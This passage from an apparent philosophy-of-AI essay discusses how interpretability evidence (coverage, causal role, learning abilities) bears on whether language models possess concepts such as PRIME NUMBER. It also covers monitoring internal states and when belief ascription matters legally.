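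Profiles need the same check. Model X's feature might work on 90% of new primes in exam questions, but on only 20% when a user needs a prime for a computer program and the word "prime" never appears. A profile measured only on exam questions would then be a poor guide to how the model handles programming tasks. To correct it, researchers would have to measure coverage, causal role and sharing again on those tasks, but they would not have to decide whether the model has the concept.

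### Using a map and making one

Even a profile that covers many settings does not show what a model could learn. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for searching it. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes that nobody has asked about before. Both then receive reports stating whether each of the 15 possible connections in a new area exists. One system makes a new map, and the other keeps the old one. No question about the first area could have revealed this difference.

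Being able to apply a rule is also different from being able to find it. In another of Wu's examples, a system classifies devices by whether they have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge. When told to pick out the devices that have a charge and also a trigger or a gate, it classifies all 16 possible devices correctly. Yet it may be unable to work out that rule from labelled examples, even when six of them are enough to single it out from the candidate rules.

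Wu distinguishes five kinds of evidence, each of which supports one claim and leaves another open. Applied to number concepts, they look like this:

| What researchers have established | What they can credit the model with | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| A state responds to primes in varied texts and affects the output | Recognising primes in such texts | Learning a new category from fresh evidence |
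| A procedure for testing primes works under known conditions | Correct answers about untested numbers | Discovering the procedure |
| The model repeatedly learns new categories from definitions | Learning from a definition | Learning from examples alone |
| The model repeatedly learns new categories from labelled examples | Learning from examples | Choosing which numbers to ask about |
| The model still uses a new category after an interruption | Keeping it through interruptions of that kind | Keeping it for longer or in other conditions |

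The second row allows researchers to draw conclusions well beyond their tests. In the map example, the search procedure explores places in order of their distance from the start, so the first route it finds to any place is a shortest one. Anyone who understands this can trust answers that nobody has checked, provided the map is accurate and the procedure runs as intended. Similarly, knowing how Model X identifies primes could justify more confidence than its results on 100 primes.

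Wu puts the Golden Gate Bridge feature in the first row and the modular addition network in the second. Understanding the network's method doesn't show that it could work out a different operation from a few examples after training. Beckmann and Queloz allow for this by distinguishing *crystallized* understanding, which a model forms during training, from *fluid* understanding, which would let it find a new principle while working on a problem. When a model proposes solutions and a separate program tests and selects them, Wu credits the whole system.

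Wu takes no position on what possessing a concept consists in, but asks researchers who report that a model "learned the concept" to say whether someone supplied the rule, whether the model inferred it, and whether the model kept it. This advice is useful, and followers of either Burge or Peacocke could take it. But the examples show only that a model can have one of these abilities without another, and in real models one may still be good evidence of the others. Wu also assumes that the representations have meaningful content, so Wu's framework can't help someone decide whether a state represents PRIME NUMBER or PRIME NUMBER OR 1.

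### Prediction, monitoring and belief

Measurements of coverage, causal role and sharing in the settings that matter predict how a model will treat new numbers. Adding that the model has the concept would not improve the prediction.

Supervisors can also monitor a system without deciding whether it possesses a concept, but they need to know what its states represent. The savings system's supervisor has to know whether the state labelled "harming" responds to financial loss, and researchers can test that without settling whether the system possesses HARM. The log should then record which cases the state has been shown to cover, since the label alone would be misleading.

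Ascribing a belief, by contrast, does answer the yes-or-no question. If Model X literally believes that 7 is prime, it can have a thought that contains PRIME NUMBER. Researchers can avoid giving that answer by writing "believes₁" and saying what role the state plays, which is enough for most scientific work. It would not be enough for a court if a law made companies liable whenever their chatbots lied. The judge would have to apply the law's word "lied", and a lie requires the speaker to believe that what it says is false.
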